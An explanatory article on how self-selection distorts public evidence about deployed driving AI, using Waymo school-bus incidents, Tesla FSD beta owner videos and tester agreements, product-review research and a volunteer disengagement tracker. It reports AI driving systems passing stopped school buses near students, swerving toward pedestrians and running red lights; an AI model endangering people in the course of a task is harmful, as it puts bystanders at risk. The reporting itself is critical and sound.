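# Selection bias when enthusiast users supply the evidence about deployed AI

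## How self-selection changes what a public record shows

Selection bias arises when the chance of something entering a record depends on what one wants to measure. Much of the public evidence about how AI products behave in everyday use is vulnerable to it because volunteers supply the evidence. Car owners film their driver-assistance software, hobbyists trade prompts that get past a chatbot's safeguards, companies invite favoured customers to try a product early, and keen programmers report how much faster they work. People either choose to join the group whose experience is recorded, which is called self-selection, or a company chooses them. Either way, the group usually differs from other users, so the record can be misleading even if every report in it is true.

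On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a driverless taxi run by Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving unit, came out of a side street towards a stopped school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The taxi stopped, then drove around the front of the bus, near students who were getting off, and down the other side. Michigan Public (2025) reported that a local station, WXIA-TV, aired video of a Waymo driving around a school bus that month. On 17 October the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), opened an investigation based on one media report. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) lists that report as the only incident on file.

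Such a video proves that this software, on a public road with nobody at the wheel, could stop for a school bus and then pass it anyway. It doesn't show how often that happened. NHTSA judged the likelihood of earlier similar incidents to be high, but it needed information from outside the video to do so. It considered its talks with Waymo and the mileage of the company's cars, which had passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and were adding about two million a week.

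The Atlanta incident prompted the school district in Austin, Texas, to review footage from its bus cameras. The district found that Waymo vehicles had illegally passed its buses 20 times since the first week of classes in August, according to FOX 7 Austin (*Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*). Its bus drivers had not reported any of these passes, so a count based on their reports would have been zero.

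### Where selection enters

Selection starts with who has access to the system. Axios (2025) noted in *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* that Waymo's cars began running in only some parts of Atlanta in the summer of 2025, so people in Atlanta could film them only there. For software that private owners buy, the price, the waiting list and the company's invitations determine who has it.

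People with access then choose where and how to use the product. One owner tests the software at the worst junction in town, while another uses it only on the motorway, where it has never caused trouble. Their failure rates will differ before either films anything. The time of use also affects which situations arise, since a robotaxi hailed at midnight will not encounter a school bus.

A bystander needs to have a phone out to record an incident, and usually does so only after something odd has already begun. The cameras in Austin, by contrast, capture vehicles that fail to stop, or to stay stopped, while the bus has its stop arms out, as the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) explained in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). Because no person decides which of those passes to film, the cameras could turn up 20 cases that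 the drivers had not acted on.

Whoever holds the footage decides whether to publish it. They may post a failure out of anger or hope of an audience, or withhold it out of brand loyalty, embarrassment, or worry about losing an invitation. Other people then decide what to pass on, and hardly anyone forwards a video of an uneventful trip. Herger (2026), in *Waymo's Uuupsis and Spin*, shared one clip of a Waymo that had backed up too far and another of a drunk reveller playing on a Waymo's roof sensor. The same post put Waymo's driverless trips at around four million a month.

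Access and use determine which drives take place, while recording, publishing and spreading determine which of those drives the public hears about. A complete log of every drive a group of enthusiasts took would remove the distortion from recording, publishing and spreading, but not from access and use. It would accurately describe the enthusiasts' driving but might be a poor guide to anyone else's.

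### What a clip can settle

People may use this kind of evidence to judge whether a given failure can happen, how often it happens, or whether the product is getting better or doing better than a rival. One authentic clip is enough to show that the failure can happen, provided that the software was in control at the time, even if a thousand other clips show smooth drives.

Calculating how often something happens requires a denominator, such as the total number of drives, miles, attempts or conversations from which the reported events come. This number can be hard to get even with good cameras. Ekbatani (2026), in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*, reported that all 519 of the Austin school district's buses had cameras and that the count of Waymo violations had reached 24 by the middle of January. Turning that count into a rate would require the number of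 times a Waymo came upon a stopped bus with its arms out, including the times it waited properly, which cameras that capture violations do not supply.

The comparison with human drivers has the same problem. According to Ekbatani, the district sees a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by vehicles of every kind, but Waymos are a small part of the traffic, so the totals alone don't show whether 24 is a low number. The NTSB's reconstruction of an incident on 12 January 2026 shows how much depends on where a clip begins and ends. The Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in another lane. The Waymo sent a question to a human assistant in Michigan ("is this a school bus with active signals?"), a fourth car went by, and the assistant wrongly answered no. The Waymo drove on and the car behind it followed. Of the six vehicles that passed the bus, only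 one was described as a Waymo. Authentic footage of just the opening seconds would show the Waymo behaving better than the people around it, but if the recording started a little later, it would show the Waymo breaking the law beside children.

It is harder still to tell whether Waymo has fixed the fault. The company issued a software update on 17 November 2025 and said it had improved matters, but Axios reported at least three further cases in Austin after the update. A recall followed in December. Coglianese (2026) reports in *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* that NHTSA opened a new query into those vehicles on 9 November 2026 and said most of the incidents had occurred after November 2025, when the company said it had completed the remedy. St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* that Waymo says it has had no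 school-bus citation since March.

Both statements can be true. The later incidents show that the update failed to eliminate the fault, but they are weak evidence about its rate, because school districts knew by then what to look for and a change in Waymo's mileage would also change the count. The months without a citation include the summer holidays, and a citation requires an official to notice the violation and issue one. A fair test would use the same cameras on the same routes before and after the update and count the encounters in each period.

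### The reporting ratio

A little algebra makes the problem exact. Suppose that a group of users has *F* failures and *S* smooth drives in some period. They publish each failure with probability *f* and each smooth drive with probability *s*. On average the public record then holds *fF* failures and *sS* smooth drives. Dividing one by the other gives the odds of failure in the record:

$$\frac{fF}{sS} = \frac{F}{S} \times \frac{f}{s}$$

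The odds of failure in the record equal the true odds times the reporting ratio *f/s*, where *f* is the chance that someone publishes a failure and *s* is the chance that someone publishes a success. When the ratio is 1, the record has the right proportions, however few people post. A ratio above 1 makes the product look worse than it is, and a ratio below 1 makes it look better.

The numbers in the table are invented. Each row starts from ten million drives.

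| Situation | True failures | Chance of posting a failure | Chance of posting a smooth drive | Posts of failures | Posts of smooth drives | Failures as a share of posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who like to post failures | 10,000 (0.1%) | 2% | 0.2% | 200 | 19,980 | 0.99% |
| Loyal users | 10,000 (0.1%) | 0.05% | 0.2% | 5 | 19,980 | 0.025% |
| Software twice as bad, users less keen to post failures | 20,000 (0.2%) | 0.5% | 0.2% | 100 | 19,960 | 0.50% |

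In the top row, 1 drive in 1,000 fails and the reporting ratio is 10, so failures make up about 1% of the record, ten times the true share. The loyal users have the same software but a reporting ratio of a quarter, so the share of failures in their record is a quarter of the true share. A reader who followed the top-row group for a year and the loyal users the next would see the share of failures fall to a fortieth of what it was, with no change in the product.

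In the bottom row, the software fails twice as often as in the top row, but the reporting ratio has dropped from 10 to 2.5, so the share of failures in the record has halved. Anyone who plotted that share over time would think the software was improving. This can happen without anyone lying. People may stop uploading a certain kind of mistake once it is no longer novel, or the most critical users may give up and sell the car.

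Collecting ten times as many posts from the same people in the same way would give the same wrong share, and the larger sample would make it look more reliable. Survey statisticians have a formula for the error that remains in a large volunteer sample. In the extreme case, people publish only failures, so *s* is zero, the ratio has no upper limit, and failures fill the whole record whatever the true failure rate is. Clips of Waymos and school buses come close to this case, since nobody has a reason to film a car that waits behind a bus.

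The reporting ratio is also the product of the ratios at the last three points of selection, which are recording, uploading and forwarding. If a dashboard camera runs all the time, a failure is no more likely to be filmed than a smooth drive. If the owner is then five times as likely to upload a failure, and viewers are four times as likely to forward it, the reporting ratio in the feed that most people see is 1 × 5 × 4 = 20. Access and use affect *F/S*, the true odds for this particular group on its chosen roads, rather than *f/s*, and those odds may differ for other users.

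Judging a trend requires only that the reporting ratio stay constant, not that it equal 1, because a constant ratio cancels when one divides this year's odds by last year's. The same applies to comparing two rival products whose users report in the same way. The record alone cannot show that either condition holds, because the observed odds depend on two unknowns, the true odds and the reporting ratio. Outside information is needed to fix the ratio or at least put bounds on it.

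### What research on product reviews found

Researchers who study online shopping have worked on this problem for years. The seller can often tell them which buyers didn't leave a review, while people who study AI clips rarely have comparable information. Their work starts from an odd pattern in online ratings, called J-shaped, in which many products get a lot of five-star reviews, fewer one-star reviews and little in between.

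Hu, Pavlou and Zhang (2017), in *On self-selection*, traced the shape to two biases. Acquisition bias arises because buyers are mostly people who already lean towards a product, so those who would have disliked it never get to review it. Underreporting bias arises when buyers with extreme opinions, good or bad, are more likely to write reviews than buyers with moderate ones. In the terms used above, acquisition bias belongs to access and underreporting bias to publishing. Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl (2020), in *The polarity of online reviews*, studied more than 280 million reviews from 25 large platforms and found the same concentration at the extremes on most of them. Its strength varied with how selective a platform's customers were about what they reviewed.

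Public ratings alone cannot rule out that customers really do either love or hate what they buy, in which case the reviews are accurate. Karaman (2021), in *Online Review Solicitations Reduce Extremity Bias in Online Review Distributions*, used data from a hotel group that hosted public reviews and also surveyed its guests privately, on a scale from 1 to 10. The 389,789 completed surveys showed what guests thought whether or not they posted a review. The hotel group also picked about a quarter of the survey takers at random and asked them to post one.

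Karaman's model is another form of the formula above. A rating's share of reviews equals its share among customers, multiplied by the chance that a customer with that rating posts and divided by the average chance of posting. Among guests who had not been asked to post, those who privately gave 4 or less made up 5% of survey takers but 10% of reviewers. Converted to odds, this is a reporting ratio of about 2 for unhappy guests relative to everyone else. Guests who gave a 7 or an 8 made up 30% of customers, but their share of unprompted reviewers was only 50 to 60% as large. Extreme opinions were therefore overrepresented, bad ones more than good ones.

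Asking people for reviews brought reviewers' private ratings closer to those of all survey takers. Karaman scored this distance, with zero for a perfect match, and found 0.078 for unprompted reviewers and 0.016 for prompted ones. But the average public rating was too high by the same amount in both groups. The unprompted reviews were not harsher partly because their writers could see the hotel's existing average on the page. Some posted ratings above their private scores, which partly offset the bias in who chose to review. Of unprompted reviewers who had privately given a 2 out of 10, 40% posted a higher rating than that score implied, against 4% of prompted reviewers.

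Only about 2% of the guests who received the survey filled it in, and the analysis covers only members of the loyalty programme, so the private ratings treated here as the truth also came from volunteers. The ratio of 2 measures only the last step, from survey to public review. It also comes from hotel stays, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a filmed near-crash.

The bias can also run in either direction. Askalidis and Malthouse (2016), in *Understanding and Overcoming Biases in Customer Reviews*, compared reviews at four online retailers and found that buyers who wrote because of an email gave up to half a star more, on average, than those who wrote unprompted, so the silent customers there were happier than the vocal ones. Sterner (2026), in *Biases in online reputation systems*, a survey of this literature, describes an experiment at the home-rental site Airbnb that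 found the opposite. Coupons for reviewing brought in more reviews, and those were more negative than the ones guests wrote unprompted. Sterner also reviews work on eBay from the years when sellers could rate buyers in return. Sellers retaliated against more than a third of buyers' negative reviews with negative reviews of their own, and fear of this kept some dissatisfied buyers quiet.

Early buyers may care about different features than later buyers do, who may put more weight on ease of use. Li and Hitt (2008) pointed out in *Self selection* that this difference can bias reviews in either direction even if every reviewer is truthful. It would also make ratings drift over time as new kinds of buyers arrive.

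The bottom row of the table simulates this kind of drift, and there is evidence of it in real reviews. At the retailers Askalidis and Malthouse studied, unprompted ratings fell over time while prompted ratings stayed level, which is hard to explain by a decline in the products. They attribute the difference to selection and to the influence of earlier reviews on later ones. Bayerl and colleagues (2025), in *The weekend effect in online reviews*, found a smaller shift of this kind within a single week. Weekend reviews are more negative, mainly because a different set of users, more prone to complain, posts on those days.

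Hu and colleagues found that shoppers consider the spread of the ratings as well as the average and try to correct for both biases, but only partly succeed. Someone who watches a clip of a car passing a school bus has no comparable count of the drives that nobody filmed.

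## Tesla owners' videos of the Full Self-Driving beta

On 20 October 2020 Tesla began sending a beta, or test version, of its Full Self-Driving (FSD) software to a small group of car owners. The software steers, brakes and turns on city streets, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when it makes a mistake. Tesla published no data on how the beta performed, so outsiders had to judge it from videos that owners filmed and posted, as Vice's *How Tesla’s ‘Self-Driving’ Beta Testers Protect the Company From Critics* explained.

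### Who received the beta

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote that the beta would first go to a few "expert & careful drivers", according to Engadget's *Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' beta releases to some drivers on October 20th* (2020). The blog TinkerTry counted about a dozen of these drivers in the first days and described most as bloggers, video makers and influencers who generally favoured Tesla. The drivers were free to post about the beta.

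Enthusiastic testers still posted videos of failures. Six days after the release, *Tesla Owner Videos Show ‘Full Self-Driving’ Beta Has a Long Way* (Schrader, 2020) described clips in which the car swerved in traffic or stopped in the middle of a turn. But a dozen people could try the software in only so many situations, and their first week's clips could not have revealed all the limitations that Tesla disclosed in a letter to California's regulator that November. The company listed road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather and unmapped roads among the things the beta could not recognise or respond to, as Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) reported.

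On 9 March 2021, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) that 824 cars were in the beta, 753 with employees and 71 with other people, according to notes in California DMV's *Public Records Act Request* (2021). The cars had driven 153,000 miles in total, an average of under 190 miles each. Tesla was about to double the group. The newcomers would include people referred by existing testers, and Tesla would check their driving records using data from their cars. Such referrals tend to bring in friends of enthusiasts.

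According to the same notes, Tesla tracked each failure or deactivation of the feature, collected video of it and sorted the events into categories. People watching customers' videos knew much less, because they saw only what some of the testers chose to upload.

Tesla also picked people who were good at catching mistakes. One well-known tester, Chuck Cook, was an airline pilot, and Marquette University Law School's *A Glimpse into Tesla’s New “Full Self Driving” Technology* (2022) observed that most people are much worse than a pilot at paying attention with nothing to do. When Cook takes the wheel in time, his video shows a near miss where a distracted driver might have crashed. So even a fair record of the software's errors from drivers like these would understate the harm to expect once ordinary owners had it.

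### What testers agreed to and what they could lose

The testers outside Tesla belonged to its Early Access Program and had to sign a non-disclosure agreement, whose wording Vice confirmed with several of them. In it, Tesla barred them from speaking to the media or giving journalists test rides. Tesla also reminded them that "there are a lot of people that want Tesla to fail" and encouraged them to share "responsibly and selectively", posting fewer videos and only those they found interesting or worth sharing.

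Posting fewer videos of every kind would not change the reporting ratio, but posting selectively can. The wording encouraged selection in both directions. Hobbyists are more likely to post a failure at a junction because they find it interesting, but a warning about people who want Tesla to fail makes them less likely to post it.

The testers mostly had an interest in holding back failures. Tesla could withdraw their access to the beta at any time, leaving them without that material for their channels. According to Vice, the vast majority posted referral links that earned them benefits such as free charging when someone used one, and many held Tesla shares. Most of those who declined Vice's interview requests said they feared losing access rather than being sued. Two said that above all they didn't want to make Tesla look bad. Tesla told the DMV that customers could apply to join by email,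 but Vice found no application process and reported that Tesla chose testers by undisclosed criteria.

Much of the selection occurred because publishing footage takes work. Rafael Santoni, the president of a Tesla owners' club who ran the YouTube channel TesLatino, said that "90 percent or more" of the time he spent testing never appeared online because publishing it would be too much work. There is no reason to think he was hiding anything. Suppose a tester publishes a tenth of their drives, and 5% of those contain a failure. The share of all drives with a failure could be anywhere from 0.5%, if none of the unpublished drives contained one, to 90.5%, if all of them did. Both extremes are implausible, but the published videos alone can't narrow the range.

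### The monorail video

On 14 September 2021 the YouTuber Galileo Russell posted a video of a Tesla running version 10 of the beta under the Seattle monorail, whose pillars stand in the middle of the road. Russell drove the route five times and was excited by how much the software had improved. On one run the car swerved into an unexpected right turn, across a crosswalk and towards several pedestrians. Russell braked, took the wheel and apologised to them.

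Taylor Ogan, a hedge fund owner who also drove a Tesla with FSD, posted a clip of that moment on Twitter, where it went viral. Russell told Ogan to delete it, complaining that Ogan had copied the video without credit. Twitter removed the clip, but other people had already posted their own copies. Russell also took down the original video and explained in the next one that "Tesla doesn't want us sharing all of the clips" because people take them out of context. Russell had wanted to show all five attempts, including the bad one, but now promised to be "more selective with what I post".

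A change like this in what people post can make software appear to improve. But the promise was not kept consistently. While Russell was explaining the promise on camera, the car mistook a short bus-stop bay for a lane and tried to drive over the kerb, and that footage stayed in the video.

### Do the clips lack context?

Testers often complain, as Russell did, that a short clip omits the rest of the drive and that people keep sharing it after Tesla has improved the software. These are fair objections to estimating failure rates from viral clips, but they don't refute the claim that the beta could turn towards people in a crosswalk.

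Restoring the missing context does little to establish how safe the software is. If the swerve was the only serious failure in Russell's five runs, the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate on that route runs from about 0.5% to 72%. Many more smooth drives would narrow the range but still not show that the software was safe. American drivers have about one crash per 483,000 miles, according to federal figures in The Dawn Project's *Tesla Full Self-Driving Safety Analysis* (2022). A system would have to drive about three times that distance, or 1.45 million miles, without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than they do. By March 2021 the whole programme had driven about a tenth of the required distance, with people at the wheel to correct the software's mistakes.

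The argument about newer versions also assumes that each version is better. While Russell was praising version 10 in Seattle, another tester, Kim Paquette in Newport, Rhode Island, found that it failed at things the car had managed before, such as making room for oncoming traffic on narrow streets. Paquette's 18-minute video shows several interventions a minute. Tesla sent out an update within a week, but Paquette reported only small improvements.

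The objection applies equally to clips of good driving. Steve Casner, a NASA researcher who studies how people work with automated machines, told Vice about a friend who had shared a video of a Tesla moving over for a motorcycle and drawn all sorts of conclusions about what Teslas could now do in traffic. Casner replied that the car doesn't think the way a person does, so handling a situation well today doesn't guarantee that it will do so tomorrow.

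David Zipper, a visiting fellow at the Harvard Kennedy School who shared the monorail clip, rejected the appeal to context. He argued that if the software steers into danger one percent of the time, it shouldn't be on the road, however well it does otherwise. Even a far lower rate would be unacceptable. Tesla could have established the rate by publishing its records. Instead, as Vice pointed out, testers could always invoke data that only the company held.

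By the testers' own standards, deleting the original video made things worse, because copies of the swerve kept circulating without the five runs that would have put it in context.

### The regulator's letter

On 12 October 2021 NHTSA (2021) wrote to Tesla about reports that the agreement limited what testers could share. NHTSA relies partly on consumer reports to evaluate possible safety defects, and called any agreement that might dissuade testers from reporting safety concerns to the agency "unacceptable". It added that limits on public sharing harmed its ability to get safety information.

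NHTSA has no cameras in customers' cars. Owners can file complaints, but a video or news report can also alert the agency to a problem that nobody has complained about, as happened with the Waymo taxi in Atlanta. An agreement restricting the videos owners share could therefore cut off a source the agency used, even if owners remained free to write to NHTSA.

An order attached to the letter required Tesla to hand over the agreements and explain how testers accepted them. Tesla also had to say whether owners who used Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, were subject to similar terms. It had to respond under oath by 1 November or face penalties of up to $22,992 a day.

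NHTSA had trouble getting the beta for its own car. In January 2022 it told Tesla that the car, which had the FSD option and had covered more than 700 miles that year, still hadn't received the software. According to InsideEVs' *Tesla To Give NHTSA Access To FSD Beta After Old Request Surfaces* (2022), Musk did not agree to turn it on until August, after the request surfaced on Twitter. With the beta, the agency could at least have chosen which roads to drive and kept every result.

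### Admission by Safety Score

NHTSA's car had a Safety Score of 99 out of 100. Tesla had introduced the score in autumn 2021, when it let owners request the beta by pressing a button. The score combined five measures: forward-collision warnings per 1,000 miles, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and the number of times Autopilot shut off because the driver wasn't paying attention. Musk first said seven days of good driving would be enough, but Tesla then published a method that used 30-day periods.

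Casner thought it sensible to grant access based on driving behaviors known to distinguish good drivers from bad ones, but warned that anyone can drive well for a short time to pass a test. Within 48 hours, owners were tweeting about how they gamed the scoring. Some drove aimlessly around the block again and again, and others avoided braking for cyclists because they would lose points for a hard stop.

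The safety score made the group of testers less like other owners. It let in careful drivers and people who wanted the beta badly enough to change how they drove for weeks. Both are more likely than the average owner to watch the software closely, and the second group is probably more likely to film it. The new testers may have been less devoted to Tesla than the invited dozen, but they were still volunteers who had made an effort to get the beta.

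The pool of users still grew quickly. Tesla said in early 2022 that almost 60,000 US cars had the software, according to Notebookcheck's *Videos of Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' mode raise concerns for experts*, and CBS News put the number of owners using it at roughly 500,000 in 2024. A change in the number of FSD videos online between two dates is therefore very weak evidence of whether the software got better or worse.

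### The employee who lost his job

AI Addict was one of the widely shared early channels. Electrek had often shared its videos but learned only in March 2022 that John Bernal, who ran the channel, had been working for Tesla (Electrek, 2022). In a February 2022 video from San Jose, Bernal's car hit a row of bollards while the beta was driving, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 187*. Tesla fired him that month.

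Bernal said that Tesla had pressured him about critical FSD videos in a video call, never in writing, and had then removed the beta from his car although he had no strikes under the Safety Score system. InsideEVs noted discrepancies in the story, such as whether Bernal had paid for FSD or received it free as an employee. Tesla may have dismissed him for reasons other than the videos. But in March 2021 employees had more than nine in ten of the cars in the programme, and any of them who heard about Bernal had good reason not to share a bad drive publicly.

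### Extra attention for influencers' routes

In 2024 Business Insider spoke to more than a dozen current and former Tesla workers, all but one of them anonymously. They said Tesla gave special treatment to data from Musk's cars and from "VIP" drivers who were likely to share their experiences online. Workers who labelled video to train the software sometimes handled those drivers' clips in a separate queue. According to Electrek's *Tesla insiders say Elon optimized Full Self-Driving routes for himself and influencers*, Tesla had also been sending its own test cars along routes that popular video makers drove.

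Some of the workers defended the practice, saying that these drivers push the system to its limits and so produce good training footage. That may well be true, but the practice affects the evidence in the same way whatever the motive.

An influencer who uploads every drive can still give viewers a misleading failure rate if the software works better on the influencer's usual roads than elsewhere. In an invented example, Tesla's staff have fixed problems on those roads, so the software fails on 1% of drives there but on 5% in most towns. The influencer's complete archive shows a failure rate of 1%, but a viewer who buys the software would face 5% in most towns.

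Repeat drives, the test that owners trust most, can also mislead if Tesla staff have concentrated on the junction being tested. Many testers drive the same awkward junction with each new version and compare the results, as Russell did at the monorail. Holding the road constant normally isolates the change in the software, but progress at a junction that staff have worked on doesn't show whether the software has improved at junctions that nobody films.

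Fred Lambert, the editor of Electrek, had used the beta for more than two years when the report came out. Influencers' videos, mainly from California, had long looked better than the performance he and his friends were getting in Quebec and the north-eastern United States. He had suspected that Tesla trained mostly on west-coast roads, which could explain some of the gap even if the report is right. Musk had repeatedly told people to watch those videos to see how good FSD was.

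### Studies of the videos

Experts and officials often had to judge the beta from whatever clips they came across. One academic told Consumer Reports that cars in videos of version 9 behaved "almost like a drunk driver". A letter to the head of California's DMV, *Tesla’s Full Self-Driving Beta Testing* (2021), raised concerns about videos of serious driving errors, though the writer admitted not knowing their context or whether they were authentic.

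The Dawn Project, a group that later ran Super Bowl advertisements against FSD, reviewed owners' videos more systematically. It found 54 videos and scored 21 of them, just over seven hours of driving, using the marking scheme of the California driving test, in which a single critical error, such as ignoring a traffic signal, means failure. The group avoided videos with strongly positive or negative titles and drew on as many channels as it could. None of the scorers was a trained driving instructor.

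Its main result was that critical errors became about half as frequent between version 8, in December 2020, and version 10, in autumn 2021. The last two rows of the table show the same comparison without the two videos with the most critical errors in each version.

| Videos counted | Footage | Critical errors | Minutes per critical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8, all 6 | 2 h 16 min | 33 | 4.1 |
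| Version 10, all 15 | 4 h 51 min | 34 | 8.6 |
| Version 8, without its worst 2 | 1 h 17 min | 11 | 7.0 |
| Version 10, without its worst 2 | 3 h 33 min | 21 | 10.2 |

The error rate falls by 52% between the two versions when all the videos are included, but by 31% without the two worst from each version, so much of the apparent progress depends on four videos. The two sets of videos also came from different stages of the programme, so the people and roads may have changed along with the software. The Dawn Project extended the trend in likely collisions and concluded that FSD would need about eight more years to match human drivers, but two data points from such small samples can't support that projection.

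The group also estimated that version 10 would collide with something thousands of times more often than a person does. That estimate compares collisions that a grader thought would have happened if the driver hadn't intervened, on roads that testers had picked, with real crashes in everyday driving. The scoring supports a narrower finding, that the software made at least one error that would fail a learner driver in 11 of the 15 version 10 videos, all of which show drives that Tesla owners chose to publish.

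In February 2022 the Washington Post had owners confirm that six of their videos were authentic, then asked experts to review them. In one, a car drove along tram tracks until the driver intervened, and in another a car narrowly missed a pedestrian. Notebookcheck reported that the experts saw no simple solution to the problems and expected reliable self-driving cars in about ten years. Owners whose videos the Post used defended the beta as a way to improve the software, although Futurism noted that one of them also thought it was a decade from ready. Six confirmed clips are good evidence about how the software goes wrong. The experts must have based their forecast on general knowledge, since the clips couldn't show when the problems would be solved.

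Xiang, Zhang and Yan (2025), in *Exploring Micro Accidents and Driver Responses in Automated Driving*, gathered videos of several makes of car from five platforms in China and the West. They searched for words such as "fail", "crash" and "takeover", found 490 videos and cut them down to 277 clips, each with one minor incident. They excluded normal driving. Risky lane changes and wrong turns made up 43% of the clips, unstable lane keeping 31%, emergency braking 20% and traffic violations 7%.

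Every clip in the collection contains a failure, so the clips can't be used to calculate how often failures happen. Xiang and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict which of four kinds of incident a clip showed, and it was correct about 74% of the time. The model can show that an incident on a rural road is especially likely to involve a lane change or a turn, but not that incidents are more common on rural roads. The paper's summary nevertheless lists rural roads among the places that pose the greatest challenges. The mix of incidents also depends on what people upload. Drivers may be reluctant to publish video of their own car running a red light, which would make violations look rarer than they are. The researchers acknowledge that owners may prefer to post the system's faults over their own.

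### Interviews with owners

Interviews can cover drives that nobody filmed. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users recruited through social media and owners' forums. Of these, 82% had the FSD beta, 91% were men and 30% were engineers. The researchers describe the participants as early adopters who do not represent users in general.

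The interviews are most useful as evidence of when people switch the software on. One driver avoided the beta in heavy traffic because "sometimes it tries to kill me". Another used it only where a new driver could safely practise. Both habits reduce the number of failures, but some owners also tested the software's limits after each new release, which increases it. Any rate of failures per mile from these people would depend on the balance between these habits as well as on the software.

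Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, reanalysed the same interviews, of which 99 were usable, and compared how safe people felt with whether the car had done what they wanted. In 26 passages about braking, people said they felt safe, but in seven of those the car had not braked as they wished. One driver felt very safe because they habitually kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. In a survey that asked only whether owners felt safe, this driver's answer would have counted as praise for the software.

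The videos also shape what owners say. For *Opportunities and Challenges of Operating Semi-Autonomous Vehicles*, Mukherjee, Kumar and Cabrera (2026) interviewed 17 FSD users in 2024, recruited through social media and personal referrals. Fifteen used FSD for at least 90% of their driving. Ten named YouTube as a source of information about the software, and some participants had learned from posts and videos which situations to watch out for. If these owners agree with the videos, it is partly because they have seen them. The only professional YouTuber in the study used FSD less than any other participant, mainly in traffic jams and on road trips.

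### What Tesla's video labelers saw

The people who label Tesla's training videos see footage that no owner chose to publish. In May 2026 Chris Kirkham and Rachael Levy of Reuters published interviews with nine former labelers and a former Tesla self-driving engineer. Seven of the nine labelers said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them. They described cars that hit animals without braking, failed to make way for emergency vehicles and drove into construction zones. Two recalled clips from the previous year in which Teslas using FSD nearly hit children.

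The labelers' work probably showed them more failures than ordinary driving would. They labeled good driving as well as bad, but some teams worked on a particular hazard, such as school buses, and one handled near misses with pedestrians. Tesla had also told the DMV in 2021 that it collected video when the feature failed or shut off. Someone who reviews clips like those all day will see many failures, however rarely the software fails. Managers controlled who saw which clips, so a labeler's impression depended heavily on the assignment.

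The nine former employees also chose to speak, and people who agree to talk to a reporter may be unhappier than the rest. About 300 people worked in the Utah labeling office at its peak, where pay was generally low and turnover was high. Reuters did not see the videos the nine described. Neither "seven of nine" nor the monorail clip is therefore an estimate of how often FSD fails.

They are still valuable witnesses because they faced different pressures from owners, with no beta access to lose and no video channel to maintain. Where their accounts match the owners' videos, owners' choices about what to post can't easily explain the match. Two former labelers had seen footage inside Tesla similar to the Dawn Project's advertisements, which showed FSD failing to stop for school buses and might otherwise have been dismissed as a campaigner's choice of clips. In the 2023 interviews, owners said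 the beta ran red lights. By May 2026 NHTSA was investigating dozens of cases in which cars using FSD had failed to stop at red lights or had turned into oncoming traffic.

Owners' posts were still influencing the software in recent years. Four former employees told Reuters that managers often started new projects in response to news reports or social media posts about FSD's mistakes. One project followed a video in which light reflecting off a passenger's watch blinded a camera and shut the system down. Posting failures can therefore help get them fixed, but publicly known mistakes are likely to be fixed first. Anyone who later retests only those mistakes will conclude that FSD has improved more than it has.

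Two large screens in the Utah office showed the labelers how many miles FSD was driving between interventions, which no clip could show. One former employee said the figure went "up and down like the stock market" with no consistent improvement. This is one person's memory, and nobody outside Tesla can check how the figure was calculated, but it does measure interventions against miles driven. CBS News noted that the safety data Musk had released by 2024 did not show how often drivers had to take over, and some owners have tried to count that themselves.

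## The FSD Community Tracker, a volunteer count of takeovers

The best known of these counts is the FSD Community Tracker, a website run by Elias Martinez, one of the earliest beta testers, who developed it with a Tesla driver in Canada. *'Elon is gambling'* (Hetzner, 2025) describes how volunteers enter each problem on the car's touchscreen as it happens and upload the entries later. Before the tracker existed, beta testers reported their own figures, which Taylor Ogan, the investor who posted the monorail clip, used to follow the software's progress, according to Electrek.

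### What the volunteers count

Under the FSD Community Tracker's definitions, a driver disengages the system by turning the wheel, braking, or pressing the accelerator to avoid being hit from behind when the car brakes hard for no reason. A light tap on the accelerator to hurry the car along is an "intervention" and doesn't count as a disengagement. Drivers classify a disengagement as critical if it involves safety, such as when they avoid an accident or the car runs a red light or drives on the wrong side of the road. Non-critical disengagements include those for a wrong lane, a clumsy merge or a courtesy to another driver.

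The headline figure, miles per critical disengagement, depends heavily on which disengagements drivers call critical. In summer 2024 Electrek reported 24,000 logged miles on version 12.3.6, with 28 miles per disengagement of any kind and 181 per critical one. That works out at about 860 disengagements, about 130 of them critical. If drivers had called one in ten of the others critical, the figure would have dropped from 181 miles to about 117.

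Drivers also have to judge what would have happened if they had not taken over. A nervous driver brakes early and logs a critical disengagement where a relaxed one would have waited, seen the car slow down by itself and logged nothing. The figure therefore depends on how cautious the drivers are as well as how well the software drives.

The volunteers are unpaid, but the site recognises its top contributors every week, which Hetzner described as a friendly competition. Rewarding people for logging more miles is harmless in itself, but it can mean that a few heavy users supply much of the data. The tracker also ranks testers by the share of their drives with no disengagement, and requires at least 1,000 miles on a version. If testers compete on that rank, they have a small reason to avoid logging a disengagement in doubtful cases.

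### Why a log is better than clips

Someone who logs a whole trip reports the uneventful miles as well as the failures, so the reporting ratio within that trip should be close to 1. The tracker also provides the denominator that the owners' videos lacked.

Volunteers still choose which trips to log, and they may log more after an update or on a route that gave trouble before. In summer 2024 the tracker held about 150,000 miles, less than one in 10,000 of the 1.6 billion Tesla claimed. A random sample of that size would have been useful, but the logged trips were not chosen at random.

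### Who relies on it

Because Tesla doesn't publish such figures, people with very different views of the company use the tracker. Christian Senger, who runs Volkswagen's autonomous-driving business, praises it as a benchmark. Journalists at Fortune and Electrek follow it from version to version.

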